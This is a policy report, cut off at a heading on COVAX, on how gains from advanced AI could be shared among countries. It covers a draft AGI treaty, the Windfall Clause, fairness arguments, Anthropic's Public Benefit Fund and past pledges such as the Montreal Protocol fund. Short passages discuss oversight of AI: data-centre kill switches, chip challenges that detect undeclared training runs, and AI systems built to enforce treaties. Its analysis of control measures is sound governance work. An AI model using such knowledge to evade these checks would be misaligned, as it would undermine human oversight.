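A treaty could set the foreign share from the start. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, by the philosopher William MacAskill, includes a draft treaty for an "Intelsat for AGI". (Intelsat was an international organisation that ran communications satellites.) MacAskill expects many of the details to be wrong and has become more hesitant about the idea since first writing the draft. But it gives percentages, so readers can see what each country would get.

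The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus four countries important to chip production: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would hire one or more companies to build AGI. Other countries, including China, could join later by investing. No member could train a very large AI model without the project's approval.

The United States would own 52 percent of the project, and the other eight founders would together own 15 percent. Later members and companies could buy another 23 percent. The remaining 10 percent would go to all countries in *good standing*, meaning those that followed certain rules. Half of that 10 percent would be divided equally among these countries and half according to population.

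Suppose the project earned $5 trillion a year, like the company in the Windfall Clause example, and paid all of it out. The United States would receive $2.6 trillion, or about $7,600 for each American. Countries in good standing would share $500 billion, almost the same amount as the company would give away under the clause.

The next table divides that $500 billion among 193 countries and 8.2 billion people, using rounded populations and assuming every country is in good standing. It leaves out any shares a country might buy.

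| Country | Population | Equal half | Population half | Share of the whole project | Total per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 1.46 billion | $1.3 billion | $44.5 billion | 0.92% | $31 |
| China | 1.41 billion | $1.3 billion | $43.0 billion | 0.89% | $31 |
| South Africa | 65 million | $1.3 billion | $2.0 billion | 0.07% | $50 |
| Malawi | 22 million | $1.3 billion | $0.7 billion | 0.04% | $89 |
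| Tuvalu | 10,000 | $1.3 billion | $0.0003 billion | 0.03% | $130,000 |

The half divided by population would give everyone about $30. The half divided equally among countries would add little for each person in India but would make everyone in Tuvalu rich. It would also reward a country for splitting in two, since each part could claim its own $1.3 billion.

Votes would be proportional to ownership. The United States could decide ordinary questions alone. Major decisions, such as when to release a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. If all nine founders agreed, their combined 67 percent would be just enough to make any major decision without the rest of the world. China could not block them even if it bought the whole 23 percent on sale.

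The founders would also have kill switches for the project's data centres, much like the strongest form of control that Trammell and Ho describe. MacAskill admits that the arrangement underrepresents most of the world's people, but suspects that the United States would not accept anything less favourable to itself.

### What recipients would have to do

To stay in good standing, a non-member country would have to show that it had not trained a very large model without permission, and it must not have carried out cyberattacks or other aggression against members. In return, it would get its share of the profits, access to models the project had released, and a fair share of resources that AI made valuable. Members would also promise not to use AI to violate its sovereignty. Only members would have the right to buy the most advanced chips.

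A country that broke the rules would lose all of this and any trade related to AI. Deciding who is in good standing counts as a major decision, so the founders could exclude a country by themselves. MacAskill names China and Russia as countries that might be excluded.

The arrangement would also be temporary, because members would have to replace it within five years of developing AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. A government would have to consider what might happen to its share at that point, when the project's owners could be far more powerful than they are today.

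### Governments, individuals and need

MacAskill's draft would pay countries, so each government would presumably decide what to do with the money. O'Keefe and colleagues describe an alternative, the Windfall Trust, which would hold the money from the Windfall Clause equally for every living person. Beneficiaries could sue trustees who mismanaged it. There could also be several trusts in different countries, so that no single government could seize everything.

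Dividing the $500 billion equally among all people would give each person about $61. India would receive $89 billion instead of $46 billion, while Tuvalu's total would fall from $1.3 billion to about $610,000. The trust would have to find and pay billions of people. O'Keefe and colleagues leave the details for later, including whether children would receive payments.

A rule based on need would concentrate the money on the poorest people. About one person in ten lives on less than the equivalent of $3 a day. If only those people received the $500 billion, each would get about $610 a year, more than half of what someone on $3 a day lives on. Very little would go to China, where few people are that poor. A fund could also do more good per dollar by paying for some things directly instead of giving cash. O'Keefe and colleagues cite research by GiveWell, a charity evaluator, that found malaria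 prevention more cost-effective than cash.

Need is harder to measure than population, and governments could keep disputing the figures. A formula based on income would also reduce what a country received as it became richer. That seems reasonable for aid, but a government that wanted a permanent stake in AI might see such a share as only temporary.

### Why everyone might have a claim

The choice of rule depends partly on why people deserve a share. *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, 2026) argues that everyone has a claim to benefit materially from advanced technology. It contrasts two inventions. In the early 1600s, a family of barber-surgeons in London invented forceps that could save mothers and babies in difficult births, and kept the invention secret for more than three generations. In 1959, an engineer at Volvo invented the modern seat belt, and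 the company let other carmakers use it for free.

The first of five arguments is based on human rights. If people have a right to essentials such as food and health care, and AI becomes the best way to provide them, those who control AI may have a duty to help. Under this argument, the poorest people have the strongest claim, but it ends once their basic needs are met.

The argument from beneficence, that people who can do something extraordinarily good with little sacrifice ought to do it, has no such limit. Critics can reply that advanced AI is very expensive to build. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh answer that the cost is small compared with the possible benefit, but they acknowledge that some philosophers think a large sacrifice is too much to demand, however much good it does.

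Their argument from luck starts with the fact that a child born in sub-Saharan Africa is 15 times as likely to die before age five as one born in a rich country. Nobody chooses where to be born, so they consider this unfair and think luckier people should help correct it. Someone could agree that it is unfair but deny having a duty to correct something they did not cause.

The argument from shared knowledge comes closest to the principle in Sanders's bill. AI companies use mathematics, science and writing that people around the world have produced over centuries. They also depend on miners, teachers and taxpayers in many countries today. The philosopher Robert Nozick argued that people don't owe anything for a public good that happens to benefit them. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that AI companies use public knowledge deliberately, on an industrial scale, to make money.

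This argument is weaker for people who have contributed little, such as young children or the inhabitants of a remote island. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh respond that nobody can measure each person's contribution, so the best practical solution is to make sure everyone benefits. That supports giving Tuvaluans something, but it is a weak argument for giving them $130,000 each.

The last argument, made by Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, is that those who profit from an unjust world economy, including AI companies, have a duty to help put it right. International rules on trade and property affect everyone, and some of them harm poor countries. For example, other states let whoever rules a country sell its oil and minerals, even if its people get nothing.

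### What inventors and investors can say in reply

Inventors and investors can answer that they took the risks and did the work. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh grant much of this. The article of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights that gives everyone a share in scientific progress also protects the "moral and material interests" of authors. Effort and skill may create an entitlement even if luck does not. People who contribute more to an invention may also deserve more of what it earns, and investors would stop investing if they expected to receive nothing.

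Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reject a right to keep all the benefits. Owning something places a duty on everyone else to leave it alone, and they doubt that inventing it can by itself impose that duty on the whole world. That duty is even harder to justify when many other people helped make the invention possible.

They don't say how large the world's share should be, so their arguments can't settle the choice between 10 and 50 percent. The inventors' reply is a weak objection to the Windfall Clause, because companies would sign it voluntarily and the company in the example would keep about 90 percent of its profits before tax. It is a stronger objection to Sanders's bill, which would take half of each company without paying the existing owners.

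The reply also does little to justify a fund for Americans only. Most Americans have done no more to invent AI than most South Africans have. American taxpayers did pay for some of the research, which may entitle them to a larger share, but it is hard to see how that could entitle them to everything.

### Whether a fair division would keep the peace

MacAskill wants countries that might steal an AI model or cut corners on safety to benefit from the project, so that they have less reason to do either. He adds that this is "also fairer". It is fairer than giving them nothing, but a division designed to prevent attacks can differ greatly from a fair one, because it favours the countries that can do the most harm.

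North Korea has about 26 million people, slightly more than Malawi, so MacAskill's formula would give it about $2.1 billion and Malawi $2.0 billion. A rule based on need might also treat the two countries similarly. A rule designed only to prevent attacks would give North Korea far more and Malawi almost nothing, because North Korea has nuclear weapons and skilled hackers and Malawi has neither.

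In the province example, the least B will accept depends on what it could get by fighting, but none of Gabriel and Kasirzadeh's arguments bases a person's claim on their government's military strength.

It is also unclear whether the formula would give China enough. In Moorhouse's example, a power would prefer 0.89 percent of the total to a race as long as its chance of winning was below about 49 percent. But that is a share of the world's resources, while China would get a share of one project's profits. In the numerical version of Tan's model, the state that came second needed 40 percent of the prize. If China believed the promise to respect its sovereignty, it might value that promise more than the $44 billion.

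Paying countries according to the harm they could do would also give them a reason to become more dangerous. Malawi, for example, could increase its payment by training hackers. MacAskill's rules avoid this by making payments depend on good behaviour, but a country that already expected to lose its good standing would have less reason to hold back from attacking.

The two aims may not compete for much of the money. China, Russia and North Korea would together receive about $52 billion under MacAskill's formula. If they kept that and the other $448 billion went to people living on less than $3 a day, each of those people would still get about $550 a year. The aims conflict more over who receives the payments. Paying people directly would be fairer, especially where rulers would keep the money. But rulers decide whether to attack, and a payment that bypassed them might do little to change their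 minds. It could still have some effect, since O'Keefe and colleagues expect people to put less pressure on their governments for drastic action if their living standards hold up.

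## What would make the promise hold

Under any rule for dividing the gains, most of the payments would fall due only after the gains arrived. By then, the state or company that made the promise might be too strong for anyone to force it to pay. In the Forethought essay on early deals, Moorhouse notes that once one side is confident it could take most of the resources by breaking a deal, it has a strong selfish reason to break it, and sanctions or a damaged reputation would no longer deter it.

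In the province example, A has promised B a permanent even split of the 100 the province yields each year. Once A's chance of winning a war reaches 95 percent, B would rather give up the province than fight, so A could stop paying and keep an extra 50 a year. The promise is credible only if breaking it would cost A at least that much. If AI later raises the yield to 100,000, the penalty has to rise to 50,000 a year. A forfeitable deposit of 200 might look generous today, but it would be far too small by then.

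### Contracts and laws

If a company signs a contract to share its profits and then stops paying, the recipients can sue, and a court can seize the company's assets. This works only if somebody has the right to bring the case and the court has the power to enforce its ruling against the company. Both conditions usually hold today, so a contract like the Windfall Clause would bind most companies, but it is less certain to bind one that has just automated most of the world's research.

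A government could write its promise into a statute, but a later parliament could repeal it. A treaty is somewhat harder to abandon, though many treaties let members withdraw after giving notice, and no court can force member states to comply.

A company's promise is easier to enforce than a state's because the company is subject to a state's laws and courts. But that state can also forbid the company to keep its promise. A Delaware judge might order an American company to pay Malawi, and Congress could then ban the payment. Foreign recipients would therefore depend on the goodwill of the American government even if the company were sincere.

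### Assets handed over in advance

While the promiser is still weak enough to need the deal, it could give something valuable to an independent custodian, such as a foundation in another country. Breaking the promise would then mean taking back somebody else's property, which is harder and more visible than failing to send a payment.

Moorhouse points out that a custodian can't hold wealth that doesn't exist yet. If a company deposited $80 billion in cash and then became a hundred times more valuable, the deposit would still be worth about $80 billion. Shares largely solve this problem. A share bought or given today is a claim on the company's later profits, so its value rises as the company becomes more valuable.

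The company could still move its most valuable business into a new firm in which the custodian owned nothing, or sell new shares to insiders below their full price. New shares sold at full price do not harm the custodian, because the company receives their value. The custodian could forbid both moves by contract, but it would again need a court to enforce the contract. The company's home state could also freeze the shares, as Western governments froze Russia's reserves.

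Owners may also be reluctant to give a custodian real independence. Unilever bought the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's and left it with an independent board to protect its social mission. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling in Israeli-occupied territory. According to Fortune (2026), Unilever's shares fell 8 percent in a week, and seven American states sold pension holdings worth almost $1 billion in total.

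Even a guardian with full legal control may be unable to exercise that control. OpenAI's nonprofit board had the right to fire its chief executive, Sam Altman, and did so in November 2023. Nearly all of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and Altman was back within days.

### Mutual dependence

A promise can hold without a court if the payer needs something from the recipient. Suppose B supplies A with chipmaking equipment worth *v* to A each year, A pays B a share *c*, and B will stop supplying for good if A stops paying. Let *δ* be what one unit next year is worth to A today. If A keeps paying, the arrangement is worth (*v* − *c*) / (1 − *δ*) to it. If A stops, it gets *v* once and nothing afterwards. A therefore keeps paying as long as

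*c* ≤ *δv*

If *v* is 60 and *δ* is 0.9, A will pay up to 54 a year. If A learns to make most of the equipment itself and *v* falls to 20, A will pay at most 18, even if it promised more.

The makers of chips and chip equipment now have considerable leverage. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, by Haydn Belfield, many of the steps in making AI chips can each be carried out by only one to three companies in the world, while each of the nuclear-related goods that supplier states control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Belfield proposes giving access to advanced chips only to those who accept oversight of their AI projects. Supplier countries could also demand a share of the gains as a condition of access.

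This leverage would be weakest in a rapid transition. Chips already delivered keep working for years, so a supplier that cut off a leading state might do little damage before the transition was over. Advanced AI might also help that state design substitutes. And the leverage belongs only to countries that supply something the leading state needs. Malawi, for example, would need a supplier such as the Netherlands or Japan to risk its own sales on Malawi's behalf.

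Companies could make themselves more dependent on other countries by building data centres abroad, where the host country could cut the power if payments stopped. The threat would work only if a company couldn't quickly move the work home. A company that feared interference would probably keep its most important work at home from the start. The host could also use the same threat for blackmail.

### Payments in stages

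A deal can also proceed in stages, so that neither side risks everything at once. Moorhouse suggests an initial agreement could cover only the resources likely to be useful within about 20 years, with a commitment to negotiate the rest near the end of that period. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provided for a review after 30 years, partly because nobody knew how valuable Antarctica would be, and Moorhouse thinks this may have made the treaty possible.

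The danger is in the last stage, when A has nothing further to gain from B. At that point *δ* is in effect zero, so A has no reason to make the final payment. If B foresees this, it has less reason to cooperate in the stage before, and the same problem can spread back through every earlier stage. A promise to renegotiate gives both sides a reason to keep cooperating, but the stronger side will get better terms, so both may race to become stronger before then. Staged deals work best when the balance of power changes slowly, which it wouldn't in a rapid transition.

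### Balanced growth with inspection

Two major powers might agree to grow at the same pace instead of making payments. Each would watch the other and retaliate against small breaches before they became large. For this to work, Moorhouse writes, each side must be able to see the other's resources, no single breach can be decisive, and both must care enough about the future to give up a quick gain. The nuclear arms treaties between Washington and Moscow similarly relied on satellites and inspectors.

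Some invented numbers show why speed matters. Suppose both sides have agreed to double their AI capacity every *T* months, but one secretly doubles it twice as often. If the other side takes *t* months to notice, the cheater's lead has grown to

2^(*t* / *T*)

If capacity doubles every year and detection takes three months, the cheater is 19 percent ahead by the time it is caught. If capacity doubles every month, the same delay gives the cheater eight times its rival's capacity. If a threefold lead would be decisive, inspectors have 19 months to catch the cheater in the slower case and less than seven weeks in the faster one.

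Large AI projects are hard to hide. Belfield estimates that by 2030 the data centre for one leading training run could use 5 gigawatts, as much electricity as a city of a million people. Auditors could also check for undeclared training runs by sending coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that didn't respond in time might be being used for such a run. The auditors wouldn't learn anything about the work itself.

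Belfield concedes that chip-based controls would be much less useful if developers found far better algorithms or learned to spread training across many sites. Counting chips would not reveal a better algorithm. Moorhouse also worries that a state might secretly accumulate the technology it needed to break away.

Each side might also have to leave itself open to attack, so that no single breach would be decisive. Moorhouse compares this to the treaty that limited American and Soviet missile defences, and suggests that both powers might want to keep some way to disable each other's AI. This resembles the mutual sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues describe, except that both sides would have agreed to it.

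### AI systems that carry out the terms

Advanced AI might make promises more binding. Moorhouse imagines each power giving an AI system the authority to retaliate if the other broke the deal, even when its own leaders no longer saw any point in doing so. This resembles the "dead hand" that Goldstein and Salib fear, but Moorhouse's system could answer a small breach with a small penalty.

A state could also install a system that would punish it for breaking its promise. In the province example, A could give an AI system the power to destroy half of A's income if A stopped paying B. The penalty would grow with the prize, unlike a cash deposit. B would have to inspect the system to make sure it worked and that A couldn't switch it off.

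The two powers could instead build an enforcer together. Moorhouse describes an impartial military, run by AI systems that both sides had designed and strong enough to deter either from breaking the agreement. States have never created a world police force, because whoever captured it could rule everyone else. Moorhouse argues that this danger might be smaller if AI systems ran the force and both sides could check that nobody had tampered with them.

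A less drastic option is for the powers to merge some of their functions until neither can easily manage alone. European countries did this with trade policy and, in many cases, their currencies. Similarly, Goldstein and Salib propose that rival powers jointly develop the most advanced AI, which they would otherwise race to control.

Inspection, staged agreements and merging all have partial precedents, although the one for merging, European integration, took decades. Nobody has tested an AI system that binds a state to its promises or an army that enforces a treaty by itself. Moorhouse is unsure whether a large deal between the United States and China could hold, but is "more hopeful than not", partly because the two countries could combine several of these mechanisms.

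That hope depends on establishing that an AI system will behave as intended in new situations, which AI researchers don't yet know how to do. If the designers got it wrong, the enforcer might punish a breach that hadn't happened or ignore a real one. Timing is also a problem, because Moorhouse's early deals offer the most before anyone knows who will win, when the AI systems that might enforce them would be least mature.

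### Five questions about any promise

A finance minister in Pretoria can't inspect a secret data centre but can read the terms of an offer to share AI's benefits. The ways these remedies fail suggest five questions to ask about those terms.

- **Is the amount fixed?** If the promiser can choose the amount later, it can keep its word by giving very little. A fixed percentage is better than a fixed sum, because it grows with the prize.
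- **Are the recipients named?** A country that is only a possible recipient can't sue, can't plan to spend the money and may lose its place to a more obedient one.
- **Who can cancel?** If the promiser can cancel alone, others can rely on the promise only while keeping it suits the promiser.
- **Can outsiders verify?** Nobody can punish a breach they haven't noticed.
- **Does it survive a change of government or owner?** The people who made the promise may be gone when it falls due.

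Who can cancel the promise matters most, because whoever can cancel it can usually also change the amount and the recipients. MacAskill's draft treaty, for example, gives exact percentages and a formula for dividing them, but the founders could declare a country in bad standing and stop payments to it.

A promise could pass all five tests and still fail, because it offers too little to change anyone's behaviour or because the state it binds later becomes strong enough to ignore it.

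### Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund

A recent promise by an AI company shows how the test works. In October 2026, a month before selling shares to the public, Anthropic announced the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund in *Investing in the public benefit* (2026). It said it would commit 5 percent of its shares to the fund, subject to stockholder approval, and that its board could add 2 percent more for every 50 percent rise in the company's value. It mentioned large donations to nonprofits and "direct distributions to specific populations" as possible uses of the fund, and gave AI's effects on workers as an example of a problem it might address. Anthropic didn't present the fund as a plan for sharing benefits among countries.

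Part of the amount is fixed. Eight days later, Anthropic filed its S-1, the document American companies submit before listing their shares. Token Runner's *Five Percent, If* (2026) quotes the clauses on the fund, in which Anthropic says it has already contributed 846,840,960 shares. That was 5 percent of its shares at the end of June, including shares it might have to issue later, for example to employees with stock options.

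The board may add up to 2 percent, or nothing, when the share price reaches a milestone. The milestones are based on the offer price, which Anthropic (2026) later set at $83, so the first two are $124.50 and $186.75. To reach a milestone, the share price must have closed above it on at least 90 of the previous 120 trading days, and the average over the last ten days must also be above it.

It is unclear whether stockholders approved the plan. On the day Anthropic filed the S-1, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Proposes Putting 5% of Shares Into Public Benefit Fund* (2026) reported that the plan still needed their approval. Token Runner found no mention of a vote in the S-1 and couldn't confirm that one had taken place. Stockholders may have approved the plan in writing, which a private company's owners can do without a public meeting. A government relying on the fund would want proof of the approval.

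Anthropic has not named any recipients, and it can still change its mind about the shares because the fund is a company that it wholly owns. AP's *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026) describes the fund as "a new entity within the company". Until Anthropic's board approves a governance structure for the fund, the board decides who gets what, and the fund's shares may be "transferred or donated to a third party, or otherwise sold". Because Anthropic in effect still owns the shares, it will have given them away only when they, or the money from selling them, reach somebody else.

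Anthropic's unusual structure offers some protection against misuse. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a Long-Term Benefit Trust whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and generally elect a majority of its board. *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed two days before trading began, kept this arrangement. The company's seven founders hold 50.1 percent of the votes on most other matters.

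The trust elects four of Anthropic's seven directors, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). But one of those four also needs the consent of a committee that the founders will probably control, according to *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026). Stavros Gadinis, a law professor interviewed in that article, notes that the trust can't decide everyday matters and might be unable to remove a majority of directors. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes that the founders and employees together could overrule the trust.

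The law adds little assurance that the promise will hold. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors must balance profit against the public good. Anthropic says this form permits directors to consider the public interest but doesn't make them directly accountable to the public. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue over how the directors strike that balance, so a country that had hoped for money from the fund couldn't sue.

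Outsiders can follow the share price and see when it passes a milestone, and a listed company has to publish its accounts. Gadinis expects the listing to reveal much more information. But nobody can check whether the fund has paid the right people until Anthropic says who they are.

The founders' votes would make a hostile takeover very difficult. But if they agreed to sell Anthropic, the buyer would get the fund too. A change of government in Washington could also affect payments abroad, since the government showed in June 2026 that it could cut off Anthropic's foreign users with a letter.

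The fund therefore does well on the first 5 percent, fairly well on verification and badly on the other questions. Anthropic could improve most of the answers by giving the shares to an outside foundation with named recipients and rules that the board couldn't change. The fund's shares carry no votes now, but such shares generally gain votes when they pass to an unaffiliated owner, so the foundation would also have a small share of the company's votes. Anthropic has said it will publish more about the fund's structure in the coming months.

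### What the fund could pay

After Anthropic's first day of trading, the Associated Press put the company's value at roughly $1.75 trillion. Five percent of that is about $87 billion, or a one-time payment of roughly $11 for each person in the world. The fund's actual stake is slightly smaller. Anthropic (2026) reported the sale of 1.127 billion shares, nearly all of them new, which reduced the stake to about 4.7 percent, and a private sale the same day reduced it a little further.

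This would be an enormous sum for a charity, but no government is likely to abandon a race for advanced AI in return for a share of it. If the money went only to the tenth of humanity living on less than $3 a day, each of them would get about $107, or roughly five weeks' income at $3 a day. If it were divided equally among everyone, China would get a single payment of about $15 billion, or $11 per citizen. That is a third of what China would get every year from MacAskill's imagined project.

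The fund could become important to other governments only if Anthropic grew enormously. The next table assumes about 18 billion shares at the start, no new shares except those the board adds to the fund, and a world population of 8.2 billion.

| Share price | Value of the shares already contributed | Value of the most the board could add | Per person without additions | Per person with all additions |
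|---|---|---|---|---|
| $83 (offer price) | $70 billion | None | $9 | $9 |
| $124.50 (first milestone) | $105 billion | $45 billion | $13 | $18 |
| $830 (ten times the offer price) | $0.7 trillion | $1.6 trillion | $86 | $275 |
| $8,300 (a hundred times) | $7 trillion | $36 trillion | $860 | $5,300 |

In the last row, Anthropic would be worth more than the world now produces in a year. The fund could then matter a great deal, but about five-sixths of its possible value would depend on the board's discretion. The share that others can count on shrinks when they would most need it. Anthropic could correct this by making the additions automatic.

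### The danger of binding too tightly

Anthropic says it chose the fund's legal form "to give adjustability between different forms of giving", and some flexibility makes sense because nobody knows what people will need after a rapid transition. A promise made in 2026 to give every school in Malawi a chatbot subscription might be worthless ten years later.

Moorhouse takes this objection further. Any deal about an uncertain future leaves somebody worse off, just as most people who insure their houses never make a claim, and that is no reason to undo it. The worrying case is a government that later realises it reasoned badly even given what it knew at the time, perhaps by selling its claim to resources in space because its ministers couldn't imagine a use for them.

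Moorhouse's safeguards include expiry dates, caps on how much anyone can commit, and grounds for voiding a deal. Some of these reduce a deal's credibility much more than others.

Expiry dates can be expensive. In the province example, B can secure 40 a year by attacking now. Suppose the deal gives B 50 a year until it expires, after which A is so strong that B gets only 15. If *T* is the number of years the deal lasts and *N* is the number of years B cares about, B prefers the deal when

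50*T* + 15(*N* − *T*) ≥ 40*N*, which means *T* ≥ 5*N* / 7

If B looks 20 years ahead, the deal has to last more than 14 years. A five-year trial period would give B almost no reason to hold back, though it might seem prudent to A.

With a cap, the winner would give up much less. For individuals, Moorhouse mentions a limit of around 10 percent of what each person might eventually own. Suppose the same limit applied to the two powers with equal chances of winning 10,000 units. The winner would hand over 1,000 and keep 9,000, while the loser would have 1,001 instead of 1. Under logarithmic utility, each power would value this deal as much as a guaranteed payoff of about 3,000 units. That is less than the 5,000 it would get from an even split, but 30 times the value of racing without a deal.

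The cap might make the promise more credible, because the winner would save only 1,000 units instead of 5,000 by breaking it. But the winner would still be nine times as rich as the loser, so a capped deal would do little to reassure a government that feared domination more than poverty.

The risk of a voiding clause depends on who can use it. Courts already release people from contracts they signed under duress or because of a serious mistake, but not for poor judgement alone. Moorhouse would allow broader grounds for voiding early deals and suggests the parties could agree in advance to let a future AI model judge. If B thought there was more than a 29 percent chance that A would use such a clause to escape at the outset, B would do better to attack. A clause that only the weaker side could use would protect that side from a bad bargain without giving the stronger side a way out, though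 the stronger side might refuse to sign.

A promise can also be binding without being permanent if any change needs the recipients' consent. Malawi could then exchange its chatbot subscriptions for medicines or cash, but the promiser couldn't cancel them by itself. With 193 countries involved, one might block a sensible change in the hope of being paid to agree, so consent from two-thirds of the recipients might have to be enough. A country in the minority could still lose something it wanted to keep, but countries in a similar position would make that decision, not the promiser.

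## How earlier promises to share turned out

A government offered a share of the gains from advanced AI will probably ask how earlier promises turned out. Powerful states have often offered others money, medicines, technology or protection, and seven of those offers are useful for comparison. For each one, the report covers what the promiser offered and to whom, what was supposed to make it keep the promise, what arrived and when, and whether the recipients changed their behaviour.

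### The Montreal Protocol's fund

In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to cut back on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. The best known were CFCs, used as coolants in refrigerators. Rich countries had done most of the damage, but their cuts would have achieved little if hundreds of millions of Chinese and Indian families had gone on to buy CFC refrigerators. China and India would not join unless they were given money and technology.

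The parties met that demand in London in June 1990 by creating the Multilateral Fund. UNEP's *Draft Decisions on the Financial Mechanism* (1990), written a month earlier, proposed that the rich countries cover "all agreed incremental costs", meaning the extra expenses a developing country took on to comply. If an Indian factory needed new machines to make refrigerators without CFCs, the fund could pay for the machines but not for the steel the factory would have bought anyway.

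The offer worked quickly. The Los Angeles Times (1990) reported that India's environment minister, Maneka Gandhi, said in London that she would urge her government to join, a day after China made a similar announcement. A year later, China confirmed that it would join, and the parties raised the fund's first budget from $160 million to $200 million, according to Hansard (1991), the record of the British parliament. India joined in 1992.

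Several rules made this promise firmer than most. Each rich country owes the fund a set share, based on the scale the United Nations uses to divide its own costs. Every three years, an expert panel estimates what developing countries will need. Rich and developing countries have equal numbers of seats on the committee that approves spending, so the donors can't run the fund alone.

The treaty also gives developing countries some protection if donors don't provide the money or technology. A country that can't meet its targets for this reason may notify the other parties. They then can't begin non-compliance proceedings against it until they have met to consider its case, according to Article 5 in the text published by the Ozone Secretariat, the treaty's UN office.

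The money came slowly at first. The Ozone Secretariat's *Report of the 5th Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* records that the head of the UN's environment programme urged governments to pay what they still owed for 1991 to 1993. In 1997 the Indian organisation Development Alternatives complained that India had been approved for only about $24 million in four years, though complying with the protocol would cost it an estimated $1.6 billion in total.

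The money did eventually come. By the end of 2025, donors had pledged $5.14 billion and the fund had paid out $3.90 billion, according to the Multilateral Fund's *Pioneering environmental change*. Its projects have reached 144 countries, which have stopped using CFCs. Worldwide, the parties have phased out 99.5 percent of the chemicals that damage ozone.

The fund probably deserves only part of the credit. The protocol also restricted trade in these chemicals with countries that stayed outside it, and substitutes turned out much cheaper than many had predicted. In *The road ahead*, the Indian magazine Down To Earth nonetheless calls the fund "pivotal" in persuading developing countries to ratify. In *Why the Montreal Protocol Is Not a Template for Multilateral Environmental Agreements*, Pfluger (2010) also credits the bargain over money and technology, but warns against treating the case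 as a model.

In 2016 the parties extended the treaty to HFCs, a family of coolants that warm the climate. Almost all parties have met their first targets, and use in developing countries began to fall in 2023, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026). But compliance is imperfect. Atmospheric measurements show more of one potent gas, HFC-23, than countries' reports can explain.

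The donors have recently become less generous. In November 2026 the parties agreed on $695 million for the next three years, but only $360 million of that is new money, compared with $525.6 million in the previous round. The expert panel had estimated the need at $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026), so the budget covers 41 to 57 percent of it. The Ozone Secretariat calls the support adequate, but many delegates said it fell short of what they needed, according to EcoPortal's *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares* (2026). The formula sets each donor's share, but donors still negotiate the total.

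### One hundred billion dollars a year for the climate

Rich countries made developing countries a far larger promise at the Copenhagen climate conference in December 2009. In the UN climate convention's *Copenhagen Accord* (2009), they committed to "a goal of mobilizing jointly USD 100 billion dollars a year by 2020".

Almost every part of that phrase left room for argument. Because the goal was joint, no country owed any particular amount. "Mobilizing" allowed rich countries to count private investment that their public money had attracted. The accord called for "new and additional" funding but set no baseline, so nobody could tell whether a donor had relabelled its existing aid. The promise applied "in the context of meaningful mitigation actions" by the recipients, but the accord did not specify which actions counted.

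The Copenhagen Accord also had weak legal standing. Some developing countries objected to the secretive way a smaller group had negotiated the text, and the conference only "took note" of it, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 7–19 December 2009* (2009).

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, has tracked the $100 billion goal since 2015 at the donors' request. Its *Climate Finance Provided and Mobilised by Developed Countries in 2013-2022* (2024) puts the total at $83.3 billion in 2020 and $89.6 billion in 2021. That left developing countries about $27 billion short over the two years. The total first passed the goal in 2022, at $115.9 billion, and reached $136.7 billion in 2024, according to the OECD's *Developed countries exceed USD 100 billion climate finance goal* (2026).

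Whether rich countries have really kept the promise depends on what counts as climate finance.

| What is counted | Amount in 2024 |
|---|---|
| Everything the OECD counts towards the goal | $136.7 billion |
| Public money only, as the OECD reports it | $101.6 billion |
| Public payments that researchers could trace | $60.4 billion |
| Oxfam's estimate of the "true value" | $33 billion to $45 billion |

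The third figure comes from *The Climate Finance Files* (Rivera, McNair and Haro Ruiz, 2026), which matched promises to recorded payments and found that the OECD's data mostly records commitments. Of the $41 billion it couldn't trace, $11.9 billion did not appear in the providers' own project records. Donors had committed the other $29.2 billion but not paid it out, and about half of that was probably still on its way.

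The charity Oxfam's estimate is lower mainly because of how it counts loans, which made up 65 percent of public climate finance in 2024. If a development bank lends Malawi $100 million at market rates, the official total rises by $100 million, though Malawi must repay all of it with interest. Oxfam Aotearoa's *Rich countries exaggerating “true value” of climate finance by around $100 billion* (2026) explains that Oxfam counts only the part of a loan that amounts to a gift. Oxfam also counts less of a project's funding if the project's link to the climate seems exaggerated.

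Many recipients had expected the money to be distributed differently. Under the accord, a "significant portion" of new multilateral funding was supposed to go through a new Green Climate Fund, but in 2022 all the multilateral climate funds provided $3.4 billion, about 3 percent of the total. Low-income countries received 7 percent of the total in 2024. Rivera and colleagues found that a single high-speed railway in India accounted for more climate finance than all the small-scale off-grid solar projects in developing countries.

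It is hard to say whether the money changed what recipients did. Nearly every developing country has since published a plan to limit its emissions, and many of them include stricter targets that depend on foreign finance. But cheap solar panels and domestic air pollution also gave governments reasons to act. The clearest effect of missing the funding target was resentment, which Rivera and colleagues say became a "sore point" in the UN negotiations.

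In 2024 governments set a new climate-finance goal of at least $300 billion a year by 2035. Pledges of public money fell by more than 70 percent in 2026, according to *Climate-finance pledges fall 70% as countries meet at COP31* (Gabbatiss, 2026). No donor faces a penalty for pledging less. Seventeen years after Copenhagen, the Center for Global Development's *Implementing Climate Finance Goals* (2026) still calls for clearer collective goals and stronger accountability.

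After a record like this, the next promise has to be larger to be accepted. In the province example, B can secure 40 a year by fighting. Suppose A offers 50 a year, and B expects to receive only 59 percent of it, the share of reported public money that Rivera and colleagues could trace. B then values the offer at about 30 and attacks. A would have to offer at least 67 to keep the peace. If B also counted the payments still on their way, it would value the offer of 50 at 36 to 38, still less than the 40 it could get by fighting.

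### COVAX and the first vaccines

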